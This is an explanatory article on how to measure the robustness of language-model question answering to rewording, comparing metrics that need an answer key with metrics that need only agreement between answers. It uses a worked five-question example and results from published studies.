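# Supervised and unsupervised robustness metrics for language-model question answering

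## One question, several wordings: what is being measured

A robustness metric for question answering measures how much rewording a question, without changing its meaning, affects a language model's answers. People phrase and mistype the same question in many ways, so a test with one clean wording per question leaves out much of what happens in practice. Supervised metrics compare each answer with a known correct one, while unsupervised metrics check whether the answers agree with each other, regardless of whether they are correct.

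Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, give a small example of the problem. They gave Llama2-chat, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, a passage on differentiable functions and asked in six ways whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The model correctly answered no when the question started with a capital letter but had no question mark, and when it was entirely in capitals. It answered yes when the question was all in lower case, when it had both the initial capital and the question mark, and when it was paraphrased in two ways, one of which asked whether the derivative is "guaranteed to be continuous". Nothing that distinguishes the two correctly answered versions from the other four would matter to a human reader.

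The problem in the Llama2 example persists in newer, much stronger models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran six multiple-choice benchmarks on two of them. The most damaging word-level change (a typo, say, or a split word) lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5. These figures are pessimistic, since they reflect the worst change in the group and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but they are still larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

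### Stable is not the same as correct

Robustness has no standard definition, and the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists this among the reasons studies are hard to compare. Its own formal definition calls a model robust to the degree that its output "remains stable or correct" when the input changes. The "or" matters because a model can be stable without being correct, for example by answering B to six wordings of a question whose correct answer is A.

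A *variant* is a changed version of a question that should keep the same correct answer. The *answer key*, which many papers call the ground truth, is the set of labelled correct answers. *Consistency* is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to all variants of a question, right or wrong. A *flip* is a change of answer between the original question and a variant. *Reliability* means giving the correct answer whatever the wording. Users want reliability, but measuring it requires an answer key, while measuring consistency does not.

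Robustness also differs from plain accuracy, the share of answers that match the key. Ackerman and colleagues tested seven models on PopQA, a set of factual questions about public figures, books, countries and the like. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, scored 13% on the original questions and 13% on the variants. Mixtral-Instruct scored 39% and then 36%. Someone who chose between the two on stability alone would take the model that is wrong 87% of the time. (Equal averages could hide flips that cancel out, but Flan-T5-XXL also tied for the smallest question-by-question change of the seven.)

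For each question, Ackerman and colleagues compare a model's score on the original wording with its average score on the variants, and they call the model robust when the two tend to be close. Because they compare scores rather than answers, they can miss changes in what the model says. If a model names a different wrong author each time someone rewords a question about who wrote a certain book, it scores zero every time, so the comparison finds no change even though no two answers agree. This can happen with four options or free text, but not on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer. When it does, the model rates as robust on a score that uses the answer key and as inconsistent on a score that doesn't.

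### Where "supervised" and "unsupervised" come from

The labels "supervised" and "unsupervised", as applied to these metrics, come from Cho and Watson, two researchers at J.P. Morgan. *MultiQ&A* (Cho and Watson, 2025) describes a system in which gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrites a question five times. Separate instances of the same model, with no shared context, then answer the original and the five rewordings, and a final component groups and scores the six answers. Cho and Watson ran the system on 376,201 questions, which produced about 2.26 million answers, and marked each metric S or U according to whether it needs the ground truth. They had already sorted much the same list of metrics this way in an appendix to *HalluciBot* (Watson and Cho, 2024).

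The terms are a little unfortunate, because in machine learning "supervised" and "unsupervised" usually describe training. A supervised learner sees examples with their correct labels, while an unsupervised one sees only the examples. Here, the model is already trained before the test begins, and both kinds of metric can be run on the same six answers. They differ only in whether the evaluator has an answer key.

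Cho and Watson note that when the ground truth is known, an evaluator can score the model's accuracy over the original question and its variants. Live use usually has no answer key, so they suggest that a user can select a group of answers, treat it as the ground truth, and compute supervised metrics on the spot. These metrics then measure agreement with the user's choice, and if that choice is wrong, the model scores higher for repeating the mistake.

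Cho and Watson make a stronger claim for the unsupervised metrics, which measure how consistent the responses are across rewordings. For exploratory work, they call these metrics "sufficient to assess LLM robustness under varying conditions". That is reasonable if robustness means stability, but even complete agreement is not sufficient if robustness means answering correctly in every wording. Cho and Watson seem well aware of this. In *HalluciBot*, they describe their agreement measures as applying regardless of correctness and note that high agreement on one incorrect answer indicates a misconception. How often agreement and correctness occur together in practice has to be determined by experiment.

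Both papers also use "reliability" to mean Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from educational testing that describes how strongly the items of a test correlate with one another. A high alpha does not mean that the model answers correctly however the question is worded.

### Kinds of variant

Researchers sort variants in different ways, but most of what they use falls under a few headings:

- Surface noise: typos, changed case, missing punctuation, extra spaces, words run together or split apart.
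- Paraphrase: the same question in other words or with another sentence structure.
- Option changes, for multiple-choice questions: the same options in another order, or with the labels X, Y, Z in place of A, B, C.
- Added context: true background information, an irrelevant passage, a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Translation into another language.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, apply ten kinds of change to financial exam questions, including translation into Spanish, French and German. One of the ten is negation, which reverses the meaning of the question and so changes the correct answer. By the definition above, a negated question isn't a variant, and an evaluator has to treat it separately because a model that gives the same answer to the original and the negated question has made a mistake. When the options are reshuffled, the letter A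 may stand in front of different text, so an evaluator has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters.

It is unclear which kind of rewording lowers scores most. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point to paraphrases and 6.5 points to word-level changes, but GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrases. Ackerman and colleagues found that paraphrases did more harm than typos and changes of case on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. Llama3-Instruct's score fell from 89% to 85% under paraphrase, but only to 88% under typos and changes of case. These differences may partly depend on who writes the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues had a language model write theirs, and they suspect that such rewriting can make a question easier by standardising its language.

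All of this assumes that the variant keeps the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues say a change preserves meaning if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information that the question needs. They had a language model judge 100 instances for each pairing of benchmark and change. Three expert annotators checked a further sample for the four riskiest changes, such as merged words and deleted function words. The crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Zhang and colleagues had a second model validate the variants that the first had written, and 98.8% passed.

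Looser methods let bad variants through. Cho and Watson asked gpt-3.5-turbo to rewrite each question in "radically different ways", and one of the five rewordings in a sample they printed asks a different question. The original asks what lives in moist forests and breaks down decaying plants, but the rewording asks in what type of forest such organisms live. The correct answer to the rewording is a kind of forest, so a model should change its answer. Neither kind of metric can correct for the bad variant. A supervised metric, which uses the original's answer key, would mark the new answer wrong, and an unsupervised metric would count the change as inconsistency.

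Watson and Cho give a good reason for rewording a question instead of asking it several times in its original form. A model may have memorised a benchmark question, wording included, during training. It then answers that wording correctly every time, so repetition will not expose the memorisation. Rewording the question might, because the model fails on a version it has never seen.

### Wording effects and sampling noise

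A language model can also change its answer when the question stays the same. It produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. A setting called temperature controls how the next piece is chosen. At temperature 0, the system always takes the most probable piece. At higher temperatures, it draws at random, favoring more probable pieces, so the same prompt can give B on one run and A on the next. Differences between answers to an identical prompt are called *sampling noise*.

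Ackerman and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the flips in the Llama2 example come from the wording, not random sampling. Cho and Watson set it to 1.0 and drew one answer per wording. When two of their six answers differ, the cause may be the rewording or chance, and we can't tell which from that experiment's data.

Watson and Cho's earlier paper separates the effect of rewording from the variation between repeated answers to the same wording. They drew six answers to the original wording of each question, then one answer to each of six wordings, with the temperature at 1.0 in both cases. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 100 when all answers match. Kappa was 81.5 for the single wording and 69.0 for the six wordings, so rewording reduced agreement by 12.5 points. But agreement was already 18.5 points below perfect with the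 original wording, and someone who saw only the 69.0 would have attributed the full 31-point shortfall to rewording. The share of questions with six correct answers out of six also fell, by 12.1 points, while accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same.

Newer work has the same difficulty. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they note that their estimate of how much the wording matters is an upper bound wherever the model answers with some randomness. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gives an idea of how large the noise can be, though for creative writing prompts and not for questions with a correct answer. Variation within a single model accounted for about 11% of the differences in originality and 34% of the differences in how much the models produced. The choice of prompt explained only 4% of the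 latter.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is stable because one prompt gives the same output on every run. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a genetics case that used two similarly worded prompts to rank the same candidate genes. Each prompt gave highly stable results over repeated runs, but the results differed between prompts. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in the instructions. The safest design runs every wording several times and compares the spread within wordings to the spread between them. This multiplies the number of model calls, which is presumably why so few studies do it.

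### Five questions, six wordings each

An invented example is easier to calculate with than any of these datasets. Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions, each with options A to D. Each question has six wordings, the original and five variants, and its options stay in the same order, so each letter always refers to the same text. The temperature is 0 to exclude sampling noise. The correct answer is always A, to make the table easy to read.

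| Question | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Variant 5 | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Q2 | A | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| Q3 | B | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| Q4 | B | B | B | B | B | B | A |
| Q5 | C | B | D | A | C | B | A |

On Q3, as in the Llama2 example, the model gets the original wording wrong but some of the variants right, so testing only the original would not show that it can often answer the question correctly. On Q2, it gets only the last two rewordings wrong. On Q5, its answers are spread over all four options.

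A supervised metric can use every column, while an unsupervised metric can use all but the last. Without that column, Q1 and Q4 are each a row of six identical letters.

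## Metrics that need the answer key

The answer key distinguishes Q1 from Q4 because the model gets Q1 right six times and Q4 wrong six times. Every supervised metric uses marks of 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for one that doesn't. The metrics differ in how they combine those marks.

### Five kinds of accuracy

*Original accuracy* uses only the original wording of each question, as an ordinary benchmark does. *Average accuracy* is the share of wordings, including the original, that the model answers correctly. *Worst-case accuracy* counts a question as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly. *Best-case accuracy* counts it as correct if the model answers at least one wording correctly. *Plurality accuracy* counts it as correct if the plurality answer, which is the one the model gives most often across the wordings, matches the key. The last three metrics also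 include the original among the wordings. For every metric, a test's score is the mean over its questions.

| Accuracy | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average | 1 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.50 |
| Worst-case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best-case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Plurality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

On Q5, B and C tie with two votes each. Both are wrong, so the tie does not affect the score. If one of them were correct, the score would depend on how the evaluator breaks ties.

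Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed original or plurality accuracy, and neither of those can exceed best-case accuracy. These inequalities hold for each question, so they also hold for the mean over all questions. If the model answers every wording of a question correctly, its original and plurality answers are both correct. If its original or plurality answer is correct, it has answered at least one wording correctly, so the question counts towards best-case accuracy. Average accuracy also lies between worst-case and best-case accuracy, because the share of correct answers to a question is 1 when all are right and 0 when none are.

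Original, average and plurality accuracy have no such fixed order. In *MultiQ&A*, voting over the six answers raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the MathQA validation questions from 49.8% to 55.5%, but lowered it on the HotpotQA training questions from 45.5% to 41.7%. Voting helps when the answer to the original wording is wrong but the most common answer is correct, as on Q3, and hurts when the reverse is true.

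The ordering is also a way to check published numbers. For free-text answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Cho and Watson report an original accuracy of 52.4%, a plurality accuracy of 28.1% and a worst-case accuracy of 61.8%. These values violate the ordering, so they can't all be right, and the last two were most likely swapped.

### What happens as wordings are added

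Adding a variant can't raise worst-case accuracy, because a question counts only if all its answers are correct, and it can't lower best-case accuracy, which requires only one correct answer per question. In the example, both are 0.40 with the original wording alone. As the variants are added from left to right, best-case accuracy rises to 0.60 at Variant 1 and 0.80 at Variant 3. Worst-case accuracy stays at 0.40 until Variant 4, where a wrong answer to Q2 lowers it to 0.20.

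Random guessing shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model picks one of *k* options at random, independently for each of *m* wordings. It is right on any one wording with probability 1/*k*, which is also its expected original, average and plurality accuracy. It is right on all of them with probability (1/*k*)ᵐ, and on at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵐ. With four options:

| Wordings | Worst-case | Average | Best-case |
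|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 25% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 25% | 57.8% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 25% | 82.2% |
| 11 | practically 0 | 25% | 95.8% |

Best-case accuracy is poor evidence of knowledge when a question has few possible answers. With six wordings, the guesser's best-case accuracy is 82%, slightly above the 80% of the model in the example. On yes/no questions, the guesser would reach 98.4%. Cho and Watson measured a best-case accuracy of 93.2% for gpt-3.5-turbo on the BoolQ validation set, which is lower than random guessing would achieve.

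Good models also score lower in the worst case than on average. If a model answered each wording correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would get all six right on 74% of questions and all eleven right on 57%. Real errors are not independent. Over all the questions in *MultiQ&A*, gpt-3.5-turbo's average accuracy was 63.9%. Independent errors at that rate would give a worst-case accuracy of about 7%, but the measured figure was 44.3%. Best-case accuracy was 79.4%, so the six answers were either all right or all wrong on roughly 65% of the questions, and whether the model got a question right depended much more on the question than on the wording.

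Worst-case accuracy depends on the number of wordings tested, so comparing it between studies is risky. A model tested on three paraphrases per question will usually look more reliable than the same model tested on ten.

### Performance drop rate

Another group of metrics compares the score on the original wording with the scores on the variants. Here *o* is the score on a question's original wording, and *v* is the mean score on its variants, this time excluding the original. The *performance drop rate*, 1 − *v*/*o*, is the fraction of the original score lost on the variants. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%.

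The measure comes from research on adversarial attacks, which rewrite a prompt to make the model fail and so seldom raise its score. Ordinary rewording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, and Ackerman and colleagues point out two defects in how the measure handles such gains. If *o* is 0 and *v* is not, the drop rate is undefined because the formula divides by zero. (When both are 0, they set it to 0.) The measure is also asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7, so one such gain cancels eight such losses in an average over many questions.

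The five questions show how much damage the undefined cases can do:

| Question | *o* | *v* | Drop rate | Normalised *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.44 |
| Q3 | 0 | 0.8 | undefined | +0.70 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5 | 0 | 0.2 | undefined | +0.30 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.13 | +0.11 |

Accuracy is higher on the variants than on the originals, 0.52 against 0.40, but the mean drop rate shows a 13% loss. That mean covers only the three questions for which the drop rate is defined, and it leaves out the two that improved. Improved questions are always left out when each answer is scored as simply right or wrong, because *o* is then 0 or 1 and a question can improve only from 0, where the drop rate is undefined. The asymmetry matters only when the original score can be a fraction, as with partial credit or an average over repeated runs.

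### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues replace the drop rate with *Cohen's h*, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions, which appears in the last column of the table. It puts each score through a transformation and then subtracts:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*v* − 2 arcsin √*o*

The result lies between −π and π, so dividing by π gives a normalised version between −1 and 1, with negative values for losses. For the fall from 0.8 to 0.1, the term is 0.644 for the variants and 2.214 for the original, so the difference is −1.571 and the normalised *h* is −0.5. The rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives +0.5. The metric is also defined when a score is 0, since the arcsine of 0 is 0.

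The transformation stretches the two ends of the scale. A fall in accuracy from 1.0 to 0.8 has a normalised size of 0.295, while an equal fall from 0.8 to 0.6 has a size of only 0.141. Differences near 0 or 1 count for more because scores there vary less by chance, so a given difference is easier to detect. This weighting is sensible for deciding whether a change is real, but less obviously right for deciding how much it matters, since a user loses the same number of correct answers in both falls.

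Cohen's *h* also has rules of thumb for interpreting its size. In normalised form, a value below about 0.064 is very small at most, up to 0.159 is small, up to 0.255 is medium, and 0.5 is very large. An evaluator can therefore decide in advance that a model passes if its average change is below the small range. The drop rate has no standard thresholds for this.

A metric can also keep or drop the sign of each score change before averaging. The signed mean shows whether rewording helps or hurts overall, while the absolute mean shows how far scores move in either direction. In the example, the signed mean is +0.11 and the absolute mean is 0.29 because Q2's score moved in the opposite direction from Q3's and Q5's.

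Gains and losses also cancel out in real models. On PopQA, Mixtral-Instruct had a signed value of −0.04, which counts as very small, but an absolute value of 0.16. IBM's Granite-Chat had values of −0.04 and 0.18 on a task of spotting abusive statements about social groups. Someone who read only the signed values would wrongly conclude that rewording barely affects either model, so the absolute value is the one to look at first when assessing robustness.

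### Measures that count only losses

Some evaluators deliberately ignore gains and count only the correct answers lost after a change. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about spreadsheets and data files. It keeps each question the same and changes the table in ways that preserve the correct answer, such as splitting it in two or adding rows explicitly marked as not being data. Its ASR measure is the share of changed versions that the model gets wrong, among questions it originally answered correctly. A second measure, RAD, averages the losses within each question, then divides the sum of those averages by the total number of source questions, including those the model never solved.

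In the five-question example, the model answers the original Q1 and Q2 correctly but answers two of their ten variants incorrectly, so ASR is 0.20. The loss is 0 on Q1 and 0.4 on Q2, and dividing the total by five questions gives a RAD of 0.08. Neither metric counts the gain on Q3, where the original answer is wrong but four of the five variants are right.

The choice of divisor can reverse a ranking. On AIDABench-QA, one of the two datasets in *TrustDABench*, the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had by far the worst ASR, at 34.9% compared with 17.0% for GPT-5.5. But its RAD was better than GPT-5.5's, at 8.1 points compared with 9.2, probably because it solved far fewer tasks to begin with and so had fewer correct answers to lose. On the other dataset, DABench, the Qwen model did worst on both measures.

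ASR avoids rewarding a model for having few correct answers to lose, but conditioning on an originally correct answer creates another problem. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) define a robustness score as the share of variants answered correctly, computed only over questions the model originally answered correctly. In the example it is 0.80, the mean of 1.0 for Q1 and 0.6 for Q2. They note that the score depends on accuracy by definition, and they advise readers to treat a correlation between robustness and accuracy across models as a result of that definition rather than a finding. The score is undefined for a model with no correct original answers. Their software returns 0 in that case, the same score as for a model that loses every correct answer it had.

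The robustness score depends on accuracy. Suppose a model answers each wording of a question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the other wordings, and *p* varies between questions. Selecting the questions with a correct original answer favours those with a high *p*. The expected robustness score is therefore the mean of *p*² divided by the mean of *p*, which equals average accuracy plus the variance of *p* divided by average accuracy. If all questions are equally hard, the variance is zero and the score equals accuracy, so a model guessing among four options would score 0.25.

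The same selection makes variants look harmful even when they aren't. Some questions enter the group because the original wording happened to suit the model, and another wording may not. In the example, accuracy within the group falls from 1.00 on the originals to 0.80 on the variants, although over all five questions it rises from 0.40 to 0.52. A one-way measure is reasonable when the evaluator cares only about losses, such as before changing a prompt template in a working product, but it can't show that the original wording was better than the others.

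### Thirteen models under paraphrase

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measure most of these accuracies for 13 models on random subsets of four question sets. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems. The models answered in free text with deterministic decoding, so sampling noise should not affect the results. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, which were checked automatically, and humans checked a sample. Answers on the two factual sets are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

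Average accuracy usually stayed within 5 points of original accuracy, and the largest gap was 7.3 points, for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500. Grades on individual questions changed much more. Faghih and colleagues compare the grade of the original answer with the most common grade over all wordings, and the two differed on up to 23% of questions. Up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained at least two different grades. Both maximums are for Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study. For GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the 13 models on both factual sets, the grade changed on 3.1% of GSM8K questions and 13.9% of SimpleQA questions.

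Average accuracy can hide changes in the grades of individual questions. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, accuracy was 16.9% both originally and by majority grade, yet the grade changed on 23.1% of questions. Based on counts calculated from the published percentages, 22 of the 385 questions went from correct to not correct, 22 went the other way, and the remaining 45 changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt. Only about half of the changes affected accuracy, and those cancelled exactly.

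On the factual sets, this majority is a vote over grades, which differs slightly from plurality accuracy, a vote over answers. If a model is asked who wrote a book in six different wordings, it might name the right author for two of them and a different wrong author for each of the other four. The plurality answer is then correct, but the most common grade is "incorrect". Ties aside, a vote over grades can give a lower accuracy than a vote over answers but never a higher one.

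The distance between worst and best case, which Faghih and colleagues call the reliability gap, is large for every model in this selection (all figures in percent, gaps in points):

| Model and question set | Original | Average | Worst-case | Best-case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 | 32.0 |
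| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8 | 29.6 | 13.1 | 51.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 31.0 | 23.4 |

GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording but only 58.5% in every wording, so nearly a quarter of its original successes depended on phrasing. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the share was about 60%. Some of these failures were non-answers. GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8% of the original SimpleQA questions and 63.6% of the reworded ones, while its share of wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%. Worst-case accuracy counts "I don't know" and a false answer as equal failures, though many users would distinguish between them.

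Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as a measure of latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. They argue that a free-text answer is very unlikely to be right by luck, since someone guessing the capital of France has thousands of cities to choose from. For most factual questions, this answers the worry about multiple-choice guessing. The argument is weaker when there are few plausible answers, because a model that gives a different likely answer for each wording will sometimes be right by chance.

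Long reasoning before the answer narrowed the gap. For Qwen-3 32B on TruthfulQA, it shrank from 31.4 to 17.8 points, although the run with reasoning covers only 275 questions, compared with 388 for the run without it. None of the 13 models is close to the 2026 frontier, so the gaps may differ in size for current systems.

A few of the published figures are inconsistent. A question adds to the gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy only if its paraphrases receive at least one correct grade and at least one other grade, so the share of paraphrase sets in conflict can't be smaller than the gap. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the paper reports 21.0% in conflict and a gap of 27.2 points, and these figures can't both describe the same wordings. It also reports two worst-case accuracies for the same model on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%. The broad pattern doesn't depend on these discrepancies, but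 the exact conflict rates and the maths results deserve some caution.

### Errors in the key and in the grading

These metrics all assume that the key is right. If the correct answer to Q4 turned out to be B, all five accuracies would rise by 0.20, and Q4 would go from an apparent complete failure to one of the two questions that the model answers reliably. Errors in the key lower the scores of the best models most. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly in every wording scores 95% on all five accuracies, and a model that has learned the key's mistakes scores higher. Comparisons between the original and its variants are less affected. Cohen's *h* for Q4 is 0 under either key, because the model's answer never changes.

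A key that is right for the original can be wrong for a changed version, as with the reworded question about moist forests. The expert audit by Shi and colleagues gives some idea of how often this happens. A language model generated the changed tasks, a rule-based program checked the edits, and another model worked out the answers without seeing how the changes had been made. Ten human experts then reviewed the remaining tasks and kept only those that received at least 90% "valid" votes. About 86% survived, so roughly one task in seven failed after passing the automatic checks. Not all of these failures were wrong keys, because they include tasks that were meant to become unanswerable, and the strict voting rule rejects some tasks that are merely doubtful. Even so, the audit suggests that relying on automatic validation alone is risky.

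Grading adds errors even when the answer key is perfect. Ackerman and colleagues mark a PopQA answer correct if it contains the expected string, which takes little compute but would accept "it was not Tolstoy" for "Tolstoy" and reject a right answer spelled differently. Cho and Watson accept a free-text WikiQA answer if its computed similarity to a labelled passage exceeds 60%. Şenol and colleagues match by type: numbers must agree within 0.001, a multiple-choice letter must follow a phrase such as "answer is", and only free-text answers can match by containment, which stops a short label from matching inside another word. If their program finds no usable answer, it scores the response as incorrect. A model that gives the right answer in an unusual form after one rewording of the question then appears to have changed its answer.

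Faghih and colleagues use four language models as judges on the factual sets. They keep a grade only if at least three judges agree, including both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, which are also among the models under test. This rule probably explains why the TruthfulQA results cover only 405 of the 511 sampled questions for GPT-4.1 and 396 for GPT-4o. The missing fifth may well be the questions that are hardest to grade, and each model is scored on a slightly different set. The paper reports no audit of the answer keys.

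Random grading errors distort worst-case and best-case accuracy much more than average accuracy. If a model is always right and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of answers, independently each time, measured average accuracy is 98%, but worst-case accuracy over six wordings is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. If the model is always wrong and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of answers, measured best-case accuracy over six wordings is about 11%. Both errors widen the gap between worst and best case, and both look like sensitivity to wording. Before attributing such a gap to the model, an evaluator should grade by hand a sample of the questions whose marks differ across wordings.

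## Metrics that need only the answers

There are many ways to measure how much a model's answers to a question agree, and Kumar and Mishra list the lack of unified metrics among the field's problems. The answers in the five-question example can score from 0.34 to 0.73 for consistency, depending on the metric.

In the formulas below, *k* is again the number of options, and *p*ₐ is the share of answers to a question that are *a*, counting the answer to the original wording.

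### Counting matches

Four of the metrics need only counting:

- *Unanimity rate*: the share of questions that get the same answer on every wording.
- *Pairwise agreement*: the share of all pairs of answers to a question that match.
- *Plurality share*: the share of wordings that get the plurality answer.
- *Flip rate*: the share of variants whose answer differs from the answer to the original wording.

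Six answers form 15 pairs. On Q2, the four As make six matching pairs and the two Bs make one, so pairwise agreement is 7/15.

| Metric | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1 | 7/15 | 7/15 | 1 | 2/15 | 0.61 |
| Plurality share | 1 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 1 | 2/6 | 0.73 |
| Flip rate | 0 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 0.40 |

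Unlike the other three metrics, the flip rate is lower when answers are more consistent, with 0 as the most consistent score. It also compares each variant with the original wording, so the result depends on which wording is the original. Q2 and Q3 both have four As and two Bs, but on Q3 the original is one of the two Bs, so four of its five variants count as flips. The other three metrics don't depend on which wording came first. A flip rate makes sense when the original has special status, such as a template already in use. If the "original" is just the wording that a benchmark's writer happened to choose, a symmetric metric is better.

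Pairwise agreement often appears under another name. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) calls it the consistency rate and calls the mean plurality share the maximum consistency rate. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), an evaluation framework from NVIDIA, adopts the consistency rate. The formula printed in both papers counts every pair twice in the numerator and once in the denominator, so complete agreement would score 2. This seems to be only a notation error, since the scores in *SCORE* make sense if each pair counts once.

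For any question, unanimity can't exceed pairwise agreement, and pairwise agreement can't exceed the plurality share, but the gaps between them can be large. Nalbandyan and colleagues gave models the same prompt with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, which measures sampling noise, not sensitivity to wording. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options, Llama-3.1 405B had a pairwise agreement of 83.3% but gave five identical answers on only 73.4% of questions. For the smaller Llama-3.1 8B, the figures were 54.4% and 37.9%. A claim that a model is "83% consistent" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the metric.

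The number of wordings also affects the metrics differently. Unanimity can only fall as an evaluator adds wordings, just like worst-case accuracy. The plurality share tends to fall too, because its minimum is one half with two wordings and lower with more. Pairwise agreement and the flip rate have the same expected value for three wordings as for thirty if the wordings come from the same source, so they are the safest metrics to compare between studies.

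### Entropy and Gibbs' M2

Cho and Watson use two measures that look at the whole spread of answers over the options. One is based on entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₐ log *p*ₐ

The sum runs over the options, and an option that nobody chose adds nothing. Entropy is 0 when all answers match and reaches its maximum, log *k*, when every option gets an equal share. Dividing by that maximum gives the *normalised entropy*, and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a consistency score, which Cho and Watson call normalised certainty:

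certainty = 1 − *H* / log *k*

On Q2, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so *H* is 0.637 in natural logarithms. Dividing by log 4, which is 1.386, gives 0.46, so the certainty is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. The base of the logarithm cancels out. Q3 also scores 0.54, the unanimous Q1 and Q4 score 1, and Q5 scores 0.04. The mean is 0.62.

The other measure, *Gibbs' M2*, comes from a 1975 sociology paper on the division of labour:

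*M2* = 1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ *p*ₐ²)

The sum of squares is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the six, with replacement, match. The factor *k*/(*k* − 1) rescales the metric so that an even spread scores 0. On Q2, the sum of squares is 20/36, or 0.56, and M2 is 0.41. The M2 scores for Q1 to Q5 are 1, 0.41, 0.41, 1 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.57.

Both measures rank the questions in the same order here, but they score a 4-to-2 split differently. An evaluator who flags every question with a score below 0.5 would flag Q2 under M2 but not under certainty. Neither score can reach exactly 0 in this example, because six answers can't be divided evenly among four options. Q5's 2-2-1-1 spread is the most inconsistent result possible.

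### Correcting for chance

Some agreement comes about by luck. A model that guesses on yes/no questions will match itself on half of all pairs. *Fleiss's kappa*, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971 for human raters who sort items into categories, subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here each wording counts as a rater. *P*ₒ is the mean pairwise agreement, which is 0.61 in the example. To find *P*ₑ, the evaluator pools the answers to all questions, calculates each option letter's share, and adds up the squared shares. The 30 answers in the example are 15 As, 12 Bs, two Cs and one D, so the shares are 0.50, 0.40, 0.07 and 0.03. This gives a *P*ₑ of 0.42 and a kappa of 0.34. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

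Pooling makes sense for human raters because the categories keep their meaning from item to item. If several doctors sort patients by diagnosis, "pneumonia" means the same for every patient. But option A on one question is unrelated to option A on the next, so how often A appears in the pool depends largely on where the test writer placed the attractive answers.

This effect can make kappa absurdly low for a model that almost always gives the same answer. Suppose the correct answer is always A, as in the example, and a model answers A to 29 of the 30 wordings and B to the other. About 93% of its answer pairs match, but chance agreement is 94% because nearly every answer in the pool is A, so kappa is −0.03. If the model answered A all 30 times, kappa would be undefined because its formula would give zero divided by zero.

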